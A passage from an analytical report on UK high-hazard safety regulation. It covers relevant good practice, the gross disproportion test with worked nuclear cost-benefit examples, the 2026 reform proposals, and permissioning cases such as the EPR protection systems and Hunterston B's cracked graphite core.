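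HSE guards against this by deciding for itself whether to recognise a practice. It looks for practices that remove a hazard or control it with engineering, and that rely as little as possible on procedures and protective equipment. The practice must also define the circumstances in which it applies. ONR's policy is to record any disagreement with industry guidance in its own guidance where it can, and to try to bring the two into line.

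These checks help, but HSE still has to judge cost and feasibility, and much of what it knows about both comes from the industry. It is at least better placed than when it faces a single firm over a single plant, because it has more time and can hear from companies whose interests differ. That advantage shrinks in an industry of three or four firms, and disappears if they all prefer the same weak standard.

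### When guidance becomes a checklist

Guidance can also gain more authority than intended. In March 2026 the UK government complained that the nuclear sector had come to interpret tolerable risk too cautiously. Its main example was ONR's figure of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the radiation dose to a member of the public from a nuclear site. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government said ONR's figure led regulators to impose costly upgrades with no health benefit.

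Formally, 0.02 millisieverts was a Basic Safety Objective, the level at which ONR stops pressing for further reductions, and not every plant had to reach it. But ONR had called it an "objective" within a set of "targets", and had told inspectors that new facilities should aim to meet the objectives where reasonably practicable. Understandably, people came to treat it as a requirement. An inspector who accepts a dose above the published figure has to defend a personal judgement, and a company waiting to start a project may find it cheaper to comply than to argue.

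A checklist can make a plant less safe as well as more expensive. HSE warns that meeting good practice may not be enough where a single event could harm many people. The firm should also ask whether other measures would reduce the risk further, and adopt any that are reasonably practicable. A firm that only checks its plant against each principle skips that question, as operators could under the fixed offshore rules before Piper Alpha. Writing a long safety case does not prevent this. According to the Hazards Forum, offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one.

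### When there is little practice to compare

ONR admits that relevant good practice is less helpful in novel or unusual circumstances, where it is usually only a starting point. In those cases, ONR expects the firm to set out every option it considered, beginning with the safest, and to explain why it rejected the others. The inspector has to rely on that record and has no outside standard for identifying what might be missing from it.

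Spaceflight from Britain is a good example. The Civil Aviation Authority, the UK's spaceflight regulator since 2021, must be satisfied that risks to the public are both ALARP and acceptable before it licenses a launch. Its guidance, *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP and acceptable risk*, adapts HSE's approach. But that approach relies heavily on established practice, and Britain had almost none in spaceflight. The first attempt to reach orbit from the UK, which failed, took place in January 2023, when Virgin Orbit released a rocket from an aircraft that had taken off from Cornwall.

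An applicant can borrow practices from countries with more experience, above all the United States, but has to show that those practices are relevant. A rule developed for launches over open ocean may not suit a flight path near inhabited islands or oil platforms. An air launch from Cornwall also offers little guidance on a rocket that takes off vertically from Shetland. A new rocket has no flight record, so even its chance of failure has to be estimated partly by judgement. The applicant employs the people best placed to make that judgement, as would a frontier AI developer with a new kind of model.

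Borrowing good practice from other industries is still better than starting with nothing. Practices such as independent review and investigating near misses transfer fairly well because they depend less on the details of the technology. But they are also the least likely to settle whether one more technical safeguard was reasonably practicable.

### The changes of 2026

Several reforms that followed the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce concern this step. In February ONR welcomed principles that encourage firms and regulators to use good practice and earlier decisions "to avoid unnecessary first-principles analysis". ONR had also set up a policy team to clear up misunderstandings about the concept through workshops for inspectors and industry, according to its *Government, regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026).

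The government went further in March. It said that under revised guidance it should be "for dutyholders to identify" relevant good practice, including practice from other high-hazard industries, and that guidance should be "a flexible tool, not a checklist". Five months earlier, ONR's guide to ALARP had told inspectors that regulators decide what counts as good practice in a specific situation, subject to the courts, and that a duty holder "may wish to consider" the matter too.

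A sensible argument for the government's position is that it puts the work on the party with more knowledge, as the reverse burden does in court, and that a firm that must search other industries may find something ONR would have missed. But the comparison is useful to a regulator largely because the standard comes from outside the dispute. If the firm picks the standard, it has a strong incentive to pick one it already meets. Much therefore depends on whether inspectors can still propose a better one.

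ONR's new policy suggests that a firm may propose a standard but the inspector need not accept it. ONR announced the policy, *Using relevant good practice in regulatory judgement*, on 30 September 2026, in a statement that a campaign website reproduced alongside Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026). In the policy, ONR explains how inspectors use good practice to inform their own independent judgements. It lists sources they may consider, including Approved Codes of Practice, international practice and practice in other sectors, and emphasises that relevant good practice is not prescribed in law. ONR says it will not lower safety standards.

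The revised SAPs are not yet final. When the review began, ONR planned to publish them in summer 2026 (ONR, 2025). Instead, it consulted on a draft from 27 July to 18 September and now expects to publish in December (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). Until then, inspectors use the 2014 edition, last updated in 2020.

In the draft, the numerical targets become "risk indicators", and two that overlapped become one. The Basic Safety Objectives become "Regulatory Focus Levels", a name meant to show that they direct ONR's attention and are not goals for firms. The consultation document from ONR (2026) also raises several of the dose values, in millisieverts:

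| Dose measure | 2014 objective | Proposed focus level |
|---|---|---|
| Employee on site who does not work directly with radiation, normal operation (per year) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Person off site, normal operation (per year) | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Person on site, fault conditions | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Person off site, fault conditions | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The new names address the government's complaint without changing anyone's legal duty, but the new values affect practice because inspectors "should not seek additional safety improvements" once a plant meets them. A site that exposes its neighbours to 0.08 millisieverts a year would be well above the old objective but below the new level. The firm would still have to reduce that dose if it reasonably could, but ONR would be unlikely to press it to do so. Since the doses are so small, it may be reasonable to use scarce inspectors elsewhere.

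The effect of simplifying the text is harder to predict. ONR has removed expectations about particular hazards and dropped the principles on graphite in advanced gas-cooled reactors, a British design whose cores contain graphite bricks. General principles on materials replace them. Shorter guidance is less likely to become a checklist and suits new reactor designs better. But it gives an inspector fewer specific passages to cite when a well-resourced licensee insists its approach is good enough, so more will depend on the detailed assessment guides and the inspector's own expertise.

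The risk values may change again before December. A government panel on the tolerability of nuclear risk was due to report by June, and ONR intends to update its risk framework once it has the panel's findings. At the end of September, Wangmo reported that, according to the Centre for British Progress, some of the promised clarifications on risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

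## Testing the argument that a further measure costs too much

A firm that already meets the relevant standards, or works where none exist, will often say that anything more would cost too much. ONR tells its inspectors to respond by asking what more the firm could do to reduce the risk and why it should not do it. The gross disproportion test governs the second question, and ONR treats the test mainly as a matter of reasoned argument and evidence. Figures can support the argument, but most come from the firm.

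### What more could the firm do?

Suppose a reactor has two emergency cooling pumps that share one power supply, so both would stop if the supply failed. ONR would expect the operator to produce an option study, which records the measures it considered and why it chose or rejected each one.

The operator lists two options. It could spend £60 million on a water tank on higher ground, which would cool the reactor by gravity, without power. Or it could test the existing supply every month instead of every quarter, which would cost almost nothing. It rejects the tank as far too expensive and chooses the extra tests.

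The list rightly starts with the safest option, which is where ONR wants firms to begin. A team that starts there has to give a reason for every step down. If it started with the existing plant, it could stop at the first improvement it found easy to defend. But this operator went from the top of the list to the bottom in one step. An inspector should ask about the options in between, such as giving one pump its own power supply, or buying a mobile generator and fitting a connection point for it.

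ONR expects option studies to cover partial measures and combinations, and to consider how long each would take. The operator might fit the connection point within weeks and install the separate supply during the next maintenance outage. Leaving out the intermediate options is probably the easiest way to bias an option study without writing anything false, because almost any cheap alternative looks sensible next to a £60 million tank.

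Other biases are harder to spot. Engineers often score options against weighted criteria, such as safety, cost and ease of maintenance. If the separate supply loses narrowly, the inspector can put more weight on safety and see whether the ranking changes. A constraint can also remove an option before anyone scores it. If the operator has ruled out any work near the control room, for example, it may have ruled out the separate supply as well, and the inspector should ask who set that constraint and why. The inspector can also check when the study was finished. If the engineers finished it after the company had ordered the equipment, they were justifying a decision already made.

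None of this reveals an option that nobody at the firm thought of. To find one, the inspector has to ask outsiders, such as equipment suppliers and operators of similar plants.

The operator may reply that the extra measure would create a new danger. ONR accepts that this can happen, for instance when a safety device activates at the wrong time. New cables for a separate supply could also start a fire. But an operator that makes this argument should be able to describe the fault and estimate how likely it is.

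### Which costs count?

The operator may accept that a separate supply would work but say that it costs too much. ONR lets it count the cost of buying and installing the equipment and training staff, plus any profit lost by shutting the reactor down for the work. The lost profit can easily exceed the price of the equipment, so a firm that wants to exaggerate has most to gain by inflating that figure. If the operator can do the work during an outage it had already planned, it may count lost profit only for the extra time the work adds.

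A firm may not argue that it cannot afford a measure. But ONR recognises that a firm with several improvements to make may have to prioritise them, and it sometimes treats this as part of the "time" or "trouble" involved. An operator could reasonably say that its electrical engineers are busy with a more urgent repair until March, and the inspector can then hold the operator to a date.

Costs that fall outside the firm's own undertaking do not count either. In ONR's example of two neighbouring sites, Site A cannot justify avoiding a safety measure by pointing to what Site B spends on controlling the resulting risk, unless the same company operates both. This rule keeps each firm responsible for its own risks, but it can hide a trade-off. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce notes that a delay to safety improvements at a naval dockyard could affect safety at sea, and that nobody has an overall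 duty to weigh the two.

The firm also cannot count wider social costs against a measure. While the reactor is shut, the country may burn more gas and pay more for electricity, but ONR believes it has no legal authority to consider decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on". Yet it usually expects the firm to count avoided clean-up costs and economic damage beyond the site as benefits of the measure. A good reason for this difference is that the firm imposes the risk of an accident on neighbours who did not choose it. But it means a firm may have to adopt a measure that leaves society as a whole worse off.

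The UK government intends to legislate so that ONR can consider national security, climate and economic growth. That would answer the criticism, but it could also give firms a new kind of argument against further safety measures, and an inspector can check an invoice for a generator much more easily than a claim about the country's energy needs.

### A worked example

The operator's risk model predicts that a separate power supply would cut the frequency of a serious accident by 0.00005 a year, or one accident every 20,000 years. Such an accident would kill 100 people. The reactor has 25 years of operation left. The calculation also needs a value for preventing a death, and £2 million is a convenient figure. (It is close to the Treasury's, which a comparison in the Taskforce's report implies is about £1.8 million.)

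The benefit of the measure is then:

0.00005 accidents a year × 100 deaths × £2 million × 25 years = £250,000

The measure prevents an average of 0.005 deaths a year, which is worth £10,000 a year. The total is undiscounted, so a death in 25 years' time has the same value as a death tomorrow.

The equipment costs £700,000 to buy and install. The work adds three days to a planned outage, and the operator loses £100,000 in profit for each day the reactor is off. The total cost is £1 million, or four times the benefit, so under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis the operator would refuse to install it.

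The law does not set a figure for gross disproportion, so it does not settle whether four times is too much. ONR cites the factors that John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in Suffolk. He suggested that a firm should spend up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, and that the factor for risks to the public should be about 2 when the risk is low and about 10 when it is higher.

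At a factor of 10, the operator would have to spend up to £2.5 million, so it must install the separate supply. At a factor of 2 its limit would be £500,000, and it could refuse.

The higher factor is the right one here. If the measure prevents one accident every 20,000 years, such accidents must happen at least that often without it. That frequency is five times the upper value in ONR's draft principles for accidents that kill 100 people or more, and ONR does not let firms use cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk. At a plant 100 times safer, a £10,000 measure would also cost four times its benefit, but that operator would have a better argument for a factor close to 2.

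Now suppose the operator puts the cost at £4 million. The planned outage was 30 days, and the extra work extends it to 33. The operator has counted all 33 days, or £3.3 million, and added the £700,000 for equipment. The ratio rises to 16, which seems to justify refusing the measure even at a factor of 10.

Suppose the risk model also understates the benefit, and the separate supply would cut the accident frequency by five times as much as the model predicts. The benefit is then £1.25 million, and the ratio of cost to benefit is 3.2 even at the inflated cost of £4 million. With both errors corrected, the ratio is 0.8, so the measure is worth more than it costs and the operator ought to install it under any version of the test.

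| Figures used | Benefit | Cost | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's risk estimate, extra outage days only | £250,000 | £1 million | 4 |
| Operator's risk estimate, whole outage | £250,000 | £4 million | 16 |
| Corrected risk estimate, whole outage | £1.25 million | £4 million | 3.2 |
| Corrected risk estimate, extra outage days only | £1.25 million | £1 million | 0.8 |

The reactor and the measure are the same in every row. An operator that underestimates risk may benefit twice, because a low estimate reduces the value of the measure and can persuade the inspector to apply a lower factor.

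### Checking the operator's figures

The operator knows the outage schedule, the prices its suppliers have quoted, its own profit margin, the failure rates in its risk model and its plans for closing the plant. An inspector cannot match that knowledge, but usually only needs to know whether the true figure is above or below the limit.

With a factor of 10 and the operator's own estimate of the benefit, the cost limit is £2.5 million. The equipment costs £700,000, which leaves £1.8 million, or 18 days of lost profit. The inspector therefore only has to decide whether the work would add more than 18 days to the outage. An experienced engineer can judge that from the schedule without seeing the company's accounts. If the estimate is close to the limit, the inspector can ask other operators what similar equipment cost them and compare the claimed daily loss with published electricity prices.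 The operator should also subtract anything it saves while the reactor is off, because the test counts lost profit, not lost revenue.

The risk reduction is harder to check because it comes from a probabilistic model that the operator's specialists built, perhaps with thousands of inputs, but the same approach helps. Even if the inspector accepted the £4 million cost, the operator would have to install the supply if the benefit reached £400,000. The benefit would reach that level if the supply reduced accident frequency by 0.00008 a year, instead of the 0.00005 the operator estimates. The operator's refusal is therefore sound only if its estimate is accurate to within a factor of 1.6, and estimates of rare accidents are seldom that accurate.

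ONR expects firms to support their calculations with sensitivity analysis, which means varying the uncertain inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. The inspector should choose some of the inputs, since a firm is unlikely to volunteer one that would undermine its case. In this example the obvious choice is the chance that the shared power supply fails when the pumps need it. The operator might have assumed one failure in every 1,000 attempts to start the supply, while the maintenance log shows two failures in 400 tests. That is five times the assumed rate, and would explain the fivefold error. Two failures are weak statistical evidence, but they are enough for the inspector to require the operator to explain where its figure came from.

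The remaining life of the plant matters just as much. If the operator says it will close the reactor in 10 years, the benefit falls from £250,000 to £100,000 and the ratio for a £1 million measure rises to 10, which is the limit. The operator might then refuse the measure and later decide to run the reactor for longer. ONR may accept such an argument if the closing date is irrevocably fixed and, typically, no more than 10 years away. An inspector can also compare the date with what the company has told its investors.

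Discounting has a smaller effect. At 3.5 per cent a year, the £250,000 becomes about £165,000 and the ratio rises from 4 to about 6.

The inspector should look for benefits that the operator has left out, as well as questioning its failure rates. An accident that killed 100 people would probably also contaminate land and force many others to leave their homes. If that cost £1 billion, preventing it would be worth another £50,000 a year on average, or £1.25 million over 25 years. This is five times the value of the lives saved in the original calculation. The total benefit would then be £1.5 million, which is more than the £1 million cost of the measure.

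ONR does not accept cost-benefit analysis as a firm's whole argument, so even a perfect calculation would not be enough. The operator still has to explain why two emergency pumps should depend on one power supply, when the reason for having two is that one can work if the other fails. A regulator with few risk analysts may do better to start with that engineering question than with the model.

### Must the disproportion be gross?

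These factors all depend on the word "gross", which does not appear in the 1974 Act. It comes from cases such as *Edwards*, and in 2011 a Supreme Court judge cast doubt on it.

In *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group*, knitting industry workers claimed compensation for hearing loss after exposure to factory noise below 90 decibels, the limit in official guidance at the time. Part of the case concerned the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The employers won by three votes to two. Lord Mance, in the majority, called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". In his view, an employer only had to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable.

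The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found that people disagree about whether this remark is binding. Lower courts must follow the reasoning that the Supreme Court needed to reach its decision, but not its other comments. The majority judged the factories by the safety standards of the period, which arguably decided the case without settling how employers should weigh cost against risk. The Taskforce also quoted an older judgment in which the test was only whether the precautions were disproportionate, without the word "gross".

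ONR and HSE still use the stricter test, and so did the High Court in 2020, in the case about the worker who fell from a delivery vehicle. The stricter test is probably the safer reading of the law. But a large firm facing an expensive measure could afford to challenge it on appeal, and the regulator would then have to defend the test as well as its own decision.

### The case for proportionality

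The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce wanted to remove the doubt by dropping gross disproportion altogether. In its interim report, in August 2025, it had recorded that many of those it consulted wanted it to review how the nuclear sector applied ALARP. Its final report proposed regulations under the 1974 Act under which the only test would be whether a measure is proportionate. Proportionality would depend on the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the harm it could cause and to how many people, the cost and difficulty of the measure, and any relevant official guidance. It would also depend on whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity" from taking place.

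The Taskforce pointed out that other countries do not use gross disproportion, and that the international body on radiation protection refers only to proportionate decisions. It also argued that nuclear firms rely too much on qualitative arguments. Firms routinely calculate how far a measure would reduce risk but seldom compare the result with the cost. The Taskforce wanted them to use cost-benefit analysis more often, and regulators to be ready to base decisions on it.

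Most of its evidence of excessive caution concerns how firms and inspectors behave. Firms often add safety features they consider unnecessary because they expect this to be cheaper than arguing with the regulator. Some newcomers fear that arguing would harm their reputation. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so it has little financial reason to resist extra costs. Inspectors may tell a firm that its proposal is not good enough without saying what would be.

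Two of the Taskforce's examples come from the assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design Hitachi-GE wanted to build in Britain. Some ONR inspectors objected to the position of the spent fuel pool, citing a limit at Sizewell B on how high the operator may lift fuel, although the two designs are fundamentally different. The alternatives included a 230-metre ramp. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after considerable delay and expense. The company also added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by only one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

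These examples show waste, but they are weak evidence against the gross disproportion test. The Taskforce described the alternatives to the fuel pool as grossly disproportionate, so the existing test led to the right result, though far too late.

A rough calculation suggests the same about the filters. The legal limit for a member of the public is 1 millisievert a year, so the filters cut a person's annual dose by perhaps 0.0001 millisieverts. On the usual assumption that the risk of a fatal cancer is about 5 per cent per sievert, this reduces one person's risk by 5 in a billion a year. At £2 million per death, that is worth about a penny a year. If 10,000 people received the full benefit for 60 years, the total would be £6,000. Even at a factor of 10, the company could have refused to spend more than £60,000, but it seems that either nobody did the calculation or nobody wanted the argument.

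The Taskforce also reported that the sector applies a factor of 10 at ONR's Basic Safety Level but only 1 at the Basic Safety Objective. Locke's lower figure for the public was about 2. If the Taskforce is correct, the test already amounts to ordinary cost-benefit analysis for very small risks, and most of the complaints concern those risks.

A stronger complaint concerns ONR's guidance. In 2006, before ONR existed, HSE's nuclear inspectors lowered some of the dose targets in the Safety Assessment Principles because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed. Good performance by some firms became an expectation for all. Changing the guidance would fix this without changing the law. A determined firm can also succeed under the present rules. According to the Taskforce, the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months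 by persuading its regulators to accept less demanding earthquake protection for a new building.

The best argument for reform is that firms should not need so much determination to test what the law means. If a word is so vague that they would rather waste millions than do so, Parliament has a good reason to clarify it.

### Objections to the change

In September 2025 non-government members of the ONR-NGO Forum (2025) complained that the Taskforce's interim report was a series of assertions and "lacked both credibility and rigour". The final report contains more case studies, but the Taskforce chose not to reference the evidence behind them, partly so that people could speak openly, which makes its account hard for outsiders to check. Some of its most striking figures also have nothing to do with ALARP. Environmental law, for example, is the reason Hinkley Point C is spending £700 million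 on fish protection that by one estimate will save a twelfth of a salmon a year.

A more serious objection, which follows from the worked example, is that a high factor protects the regulator against errors in the firm's figures. With both errors corrected, the separate power supply costs £1 million and is worth £1.25 million. Under a plain test of proportionality, the operator could avoid installing it by overstating the cost by a little more than 25 per cent, which an inspector would struggle to detect. At a factor of 10, the operator would have to claim a cost of more than £12.5 million. Gross disproportion therefore also compensates for the regulator's ignorance, although its critics usually treat it only as a preference for safety over money.

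The factor is crude because an honest operator with accurate figures has to spend as much as a dishonest one. At a factor of 10, it may spend £10 for every £1 of benefit. A lower factor would do less harm if the regulator had enough analysts to check the figures properly. Reducing both the factor and the number of analysts would be much riskier.

The proposed list of considerations would not necessarily prevent disputes either, because a court would still have to decide how much weight to give each one. Almost any operator could say that an expensive measure threatens a desirable activity, and its managers would know best whether the threat was real. The 1974 Act also covers factories, building sites and oil platforms, so a new definition written for nuclear power could weaken the duty in industries that the Taskforce did not examine.

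Others think the proposal is too timid. The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *Britain invented nuclear power. Why did it forget how to build it?* that the government should scrap ALARP. It says regulators take the blame if they approve an unsafe design but bear none of the cost of demanding changes. This is a fair point, but regulators would have the same incentives under a different legal test. The institute also says that the Hinkley Point C design cost 27 per cent less in France and 53 per cent less in Finland. Many things besides safety law affect the cost of a power station, so the comparison does not show how much ALARP contributed.

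ONR has meanwhile been training its inspectors to notice when they are pursuing an insignificant risk and to move on to something more important, according to a witness who appears to have been speaking for the regulator in evidence to the UK Parliament. If the main problem is that people do not apply the existing test, this training may achieve more than a new definition.

### The position in December 2026

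The UK government accepted the principle of the Taskforce's recommendation but promised something different. In March 2026 it said it would define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, to help nuclear employers understand what the term means in practice, but it did not say it would replace the test. It promised to consult by the summer, maintain the level of protection for workers and the public, and finalise any changes before the end of the year.

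If Parliament adopted a definition based on factors like Locke's, inspectors would have a clear limit to enforce, but firms would know exactly how much they had to change their figures to avoid a measure. A definition in words would be harder to manipulate but would leave much of the present uncertainty.

It is unclear whether the government ever held the consultation. ONR did consult over the summer, but on its own Safety Assessment Principles, which cannot change the legal test. In mid-September, World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) described the regulators' progress without mentioning the definition. At the end of that month, Wangmo reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations.

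There is also no sign of a change in the law. The government introduced an Energy Independence Bill on 4 November, but Travers Smith's *The Energy Independence Bill* (2026) does not list nuclear safety among its main subjects. According to Bradstock's *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (2026), the government still planned to complete its nuclear reforms by the end of 2027. In early December, then, inspectors were apparently still using the test from *Edwards*, and the government had a few weeks left to meet its own deadline for defining it.

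## Withholding permission until the regulator is satisfied

The operator in the worked example could keep its reactor running while it argued about a separate power supply. Every month of argument postponed a £1 million bill, and it was up to ONR to end the delay. A permissioning regime reverses this, because an activity may not start or continue until the regulator has agreed to it. The plant stands idle until the regulator is convinced, and the duty holder bears the cost of the delay.

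Suppose the reactor has to stay shut until the dispute ends, the operator loses £100,000 in profit each day, and it thinks it has an even chance of winning. Winning would save it £1 million, so the dispute is worth £500,000 on average before counting lost profit, and five days of delay would cancel that gain. Even an operator certain of winning would do better to install the supply if it expected the dispute to last more than ten days.

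The regulator gets this advantage without knowing more than the firm. It has to explain why the evidence does not satisfy it, but it does not have to prove that a further measure is reasonably practicable. Unfortunately, the operator has the same incentive to comply when the regulator is wrong, so it would also pay £1 million for a measure with almost no safety benefit. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found firms doing much the same, adding features they thought unnecessary.

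### Permission for a nuclear plant

A new reactor design usually goes first through generic design assessment (GDA), in which ONR and the Environment Agency examine it before anyone proposes building it at a particular site. Inspectors used to do much of their work during construction. In *A guide to enabling regulation* (2020), ONR says Sizewell B was significantly delayed by late design changes, some of which came from regulatory concerns. Under GDA, regulators can raise such concerns while the design exists only on paper and before investors have committed their money.

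The inspectors look first at the designer's claims, then at its arguments, and finally at a sample of the evidence. ONR acknowledges in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) that the process does not legally bind the designer. A designer takes part because investors want to know what the regulator will require and what it will cost. If ONR is satisfied, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation. It can also issue an interim confirmation, with a list of issues to resolve before safety-related construction begins.

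The company that will build and run the plant then needs a site licence, which comes with 36 conditions, and breaking any of them is an offence. ONR keeps checking after it grants the licence. The company behind Hinkley Point C was new and did not have mature arrangements for every condition when it received its licence in November 2012. ONR immediately required only the arrangements that were already relevant, and left the rest until the work they governed was due to start.

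The licence conditions on construction and commissioning let ONR divide the work into stages and forbid the licensee to begin the next stage without ONR's consent. The boundary between two stages is called a hold point, such as pouring the first safety-related concrete or loading fuel. Once the reactor is running, the licensee must shut it down periodically for inspection and maintenance, and may need ONR's consent to restart it.

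ONR calls these its primary powers, because they come directly from the licence conditions. It also has derived powers, which come from the licensee's own arrangements for complying with a condition. For example, a licensee's procedure for modifying its plant might require ONR's agreement to the most significant changes.

Each permission gives ONR leverage but also takes up its time. When the Wylfa power station on Anglesey stopped generating, the licensee would have needed new permission to change any operating rule that ONR had formally approved. ONR feared this would delay removing the fuel, the main hazard on the site, so it withdrew its approval of the rules and let the licensee amend them itself.

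*Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) tells ONR's inspectors how to examine a submission before such a decision. They should decide what a good submission would contain before reading much of it, or they may not notice what is missing. Since they can seldom read everything, Dallas recommends a "deep thin slice", in which an inspector follows a few claims through every layer of references to the underlying data. A manager's verbal assurance is not enough for a claim that is central to the case. Inspectors should not be reluctant to reject a submission that does not adequately support its claims.

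### Acceptance offshore

The main permission offshore is HSE's acceptance of the safety case. Under the 2015 regulations, the operator of a new production platform must notify HSE of the design early enough to take account of HSE's comments. The operator then submits a full safety case, normally at least six months before operations start, and may not operate until HSE has accepted it. The inspectors assess the case as a team, and HSE requires them to reach a collective judgement on gross disproportion.

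It is an offence to operate without acceptance, but acceptance means only that HSE is satisfied that the arrangements in the safety case, taken as a whole, are likely to comply with the law if the duty holder carries them out. HSE does not certify that the platform is safe, that every calculation is correct, or that the crew follow the procedures. The duty holder must still reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, and if it fails to, the letter of acceptance is not a defence.

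Since 2005, an accepted safety case has lasted for the life of the installation, whereas the 1992 regulations made operators resubmit theirs every three years. The duty holder must review the case every five years and send HSE a summary of each review. HSE can also order an earlier review, and it must accept any material change to the case before the change takes effect.

HSE's leverage is therefore greatest before the platform starts operating. During a five-yearly review the platform keeps operating, and an HSE team that is unhappy with the summary has to take action itself. A proposed change restores some of this leverage, although the duty holder first judges whether the change is material.

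### The EPR's protection systems

The EPR is the reactor now under construction at Hinkley Point C. Its French designers, EDF and AREVA, submitted it for GDA. By early 2009, HSE's nuclear inspectors (who became ONR in 2011) were worried about the systems that would shut the reactor down in an emergency.

Both of these systems relied on computers. The companies claimed that the main one would fail no more than once in 100,000 demands and the backup no more than once in 10,000. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same demand is at most one in a billion.

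The inspectors set out their objections in a letter of 16 April, HSE's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009), and warned the companies that the problem might prevent a successful outcome. Nuclear standards normally limit the claim for a computer-based system to one failure in 10,000 demands, so the claim for the main system exceeded the limit. The claim for the backup was right at the limit, although as far as HSE knew its manufacturer had not developed it to the nuclear standards for protection systems. One reason for caution is that such claims are very hard to test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, an engineer would need about 300,000 realistic tests without a failure.

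HSE also doubted that the two systems were independent. The same company had originally developed both, and there were many connections between them. Less important systems could send signals to the main protection system, whereas the usual British practice was to let information flow only the other way. As with the two shut-off valves, a shared fault could disable both systems. If that happened once in a million demands, the combined failure rate would be 1,000 times higher than the companies claimed.

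HSE could compare EDF and AREVA's design with Sizewell B, where the computerised protection system had a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 and the second system did not use a computer. For the most frequent faults, the claimed rate for the two together was one in 10 million. EDF and AREVA claimed a rate 100 times lower, although both of their systems used computers.

The companies could not simply lower their figures, because their own sensitivity study showed that more credible values would bring the whole plant's estimated risk close to or above the Basic Safety Levels.

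The letter listed 18 draft actions. HSE asked the companies to justify the reliability figures individually and in combination, to show that the systems were independent, and to find ways to rely on them less. It also asked whether a backup without computers was reasonably practicable. It had good reason to think so, because the EPR at Olkiluoto in Finland already had one. The Finnish and American versions also had a control-room display built to the highest safety class, which the British version lacked. HSE did not need a detailed cost estimate for these features, because the designer would have had to explain why it could not provide in Britain what it was providing elsewhere.

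HSE wanted a plan by 22 May and a full response by the end of August, although it would accept a concept with a commitment to design it in detail later. Its control systems specialists led the work, with help from an outside contractor. They also compared notes with the Finnish regulator and the French regulator, ASN, which had similar concerns. In November 2009 the three regulators said in ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009) that the original design did not comply with the principle that safety systems should be independent of control systems. Their joint position made it hard for EDF and AREVA to dismiss the objection as peculiar to Britain.

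The companies agreed to add a non-computerised backup, make communication from the main protection system one-way, justify any exceptions individually, and provide displays and manual controls of the highest safety class. They also reduced their reliability claims, as recorded in ONR's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011).

| System | Original claim (failures per demand) | Revised claim |
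|---|---|---|
| Main computer-based protection system | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Computer-based backup | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Backup without computers | Not in the design | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying the three revised figures gives one in a billion again. But the two original claims are now less ambitious, and a software fault that disabled both computers should leave the third system working. ONR still questioned the multiplication, because all three systems might depend on the same equipment to process sensor signals. The companies later proposed more varied equipment.

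HSE closed the issue in November 2010, 19 months after its letter. EDF Energy's chief executive, Vincent de Rivaz, called this "very good news for the EPR", Nuclear Engineering International reported. However, HSE had closed it largely on the basis of promises. A year later ONR still had no detailed design for the new backup, so it made the design one of the issues to resolve before construction. ONR found the companies' further submissions sufficient in *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (March 2013), almost four years after the letter, though the detailed design was still to come.

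### The cracked core at Hunterston B

Hunterston B, on the west coast of Scotland, had two advanced gas-cooled reactors, each with a core of about 3,000 graphite bricks. The fuel and control rods sat in channels through the graphite. Radiation makes the bricks shrink and eventually crack, and if enough of them moved out of line, the control rods might not be able to enter and shut the reactor down.

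EDF's safety case for Reactor 3 set an operating limit of 350 cracked bricks. It also contained an analysis that the core would still be safe with 700. In March 2018 an inspection found more than 350. EDF's model had not allowed for cracks in one brick causing cracks in its neighbours.

EDF Energy's *Hunterston B Update* (May 2018) said that the reactor could return to operation but would stay offline while the company worked with ONR on a longer-term safety case. In the new case, EDF asked to run the reactor for about six months. It claimed that the control rods would still enter the core at the end of that period, even during an earthquake of a severity expected only once in 10,000 years. It also raised the number of cracked bricks it considered tolerable from 700 to 1,331.

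ONR's specialists in graphite, civil engineering and fault analysis assessed the case. They had help from advisers independent of EDF, who made their own predictions of the state of the core. While the specialists were at work, an inspection of Reactor 4 in January 2020 produced new data, and ONR asked EDF to run its predictions for Reactor 3 again with the new data included. The results are in ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020):

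| Type of brick | Predicted after six months | Level EDF had assessed as tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| One crack, more than 6 mm open | 131 | 1,031 |
| Two or more cracks | 49 | 300 |
| All cracked bricks | 781 | 1,331 |

The new tolerable level of 1,331 counts only seriously cracked bricks, and the prediction included only 180 of those. The predicted total of 781 was higher than the old tolerable level of 700, which at first made it seem that EDF had moved the limit to suit the reactor. However, about 600 of the 781 bricks would have a single crack no more than 6 millimetres open, and such bricks behave much like intact ones.

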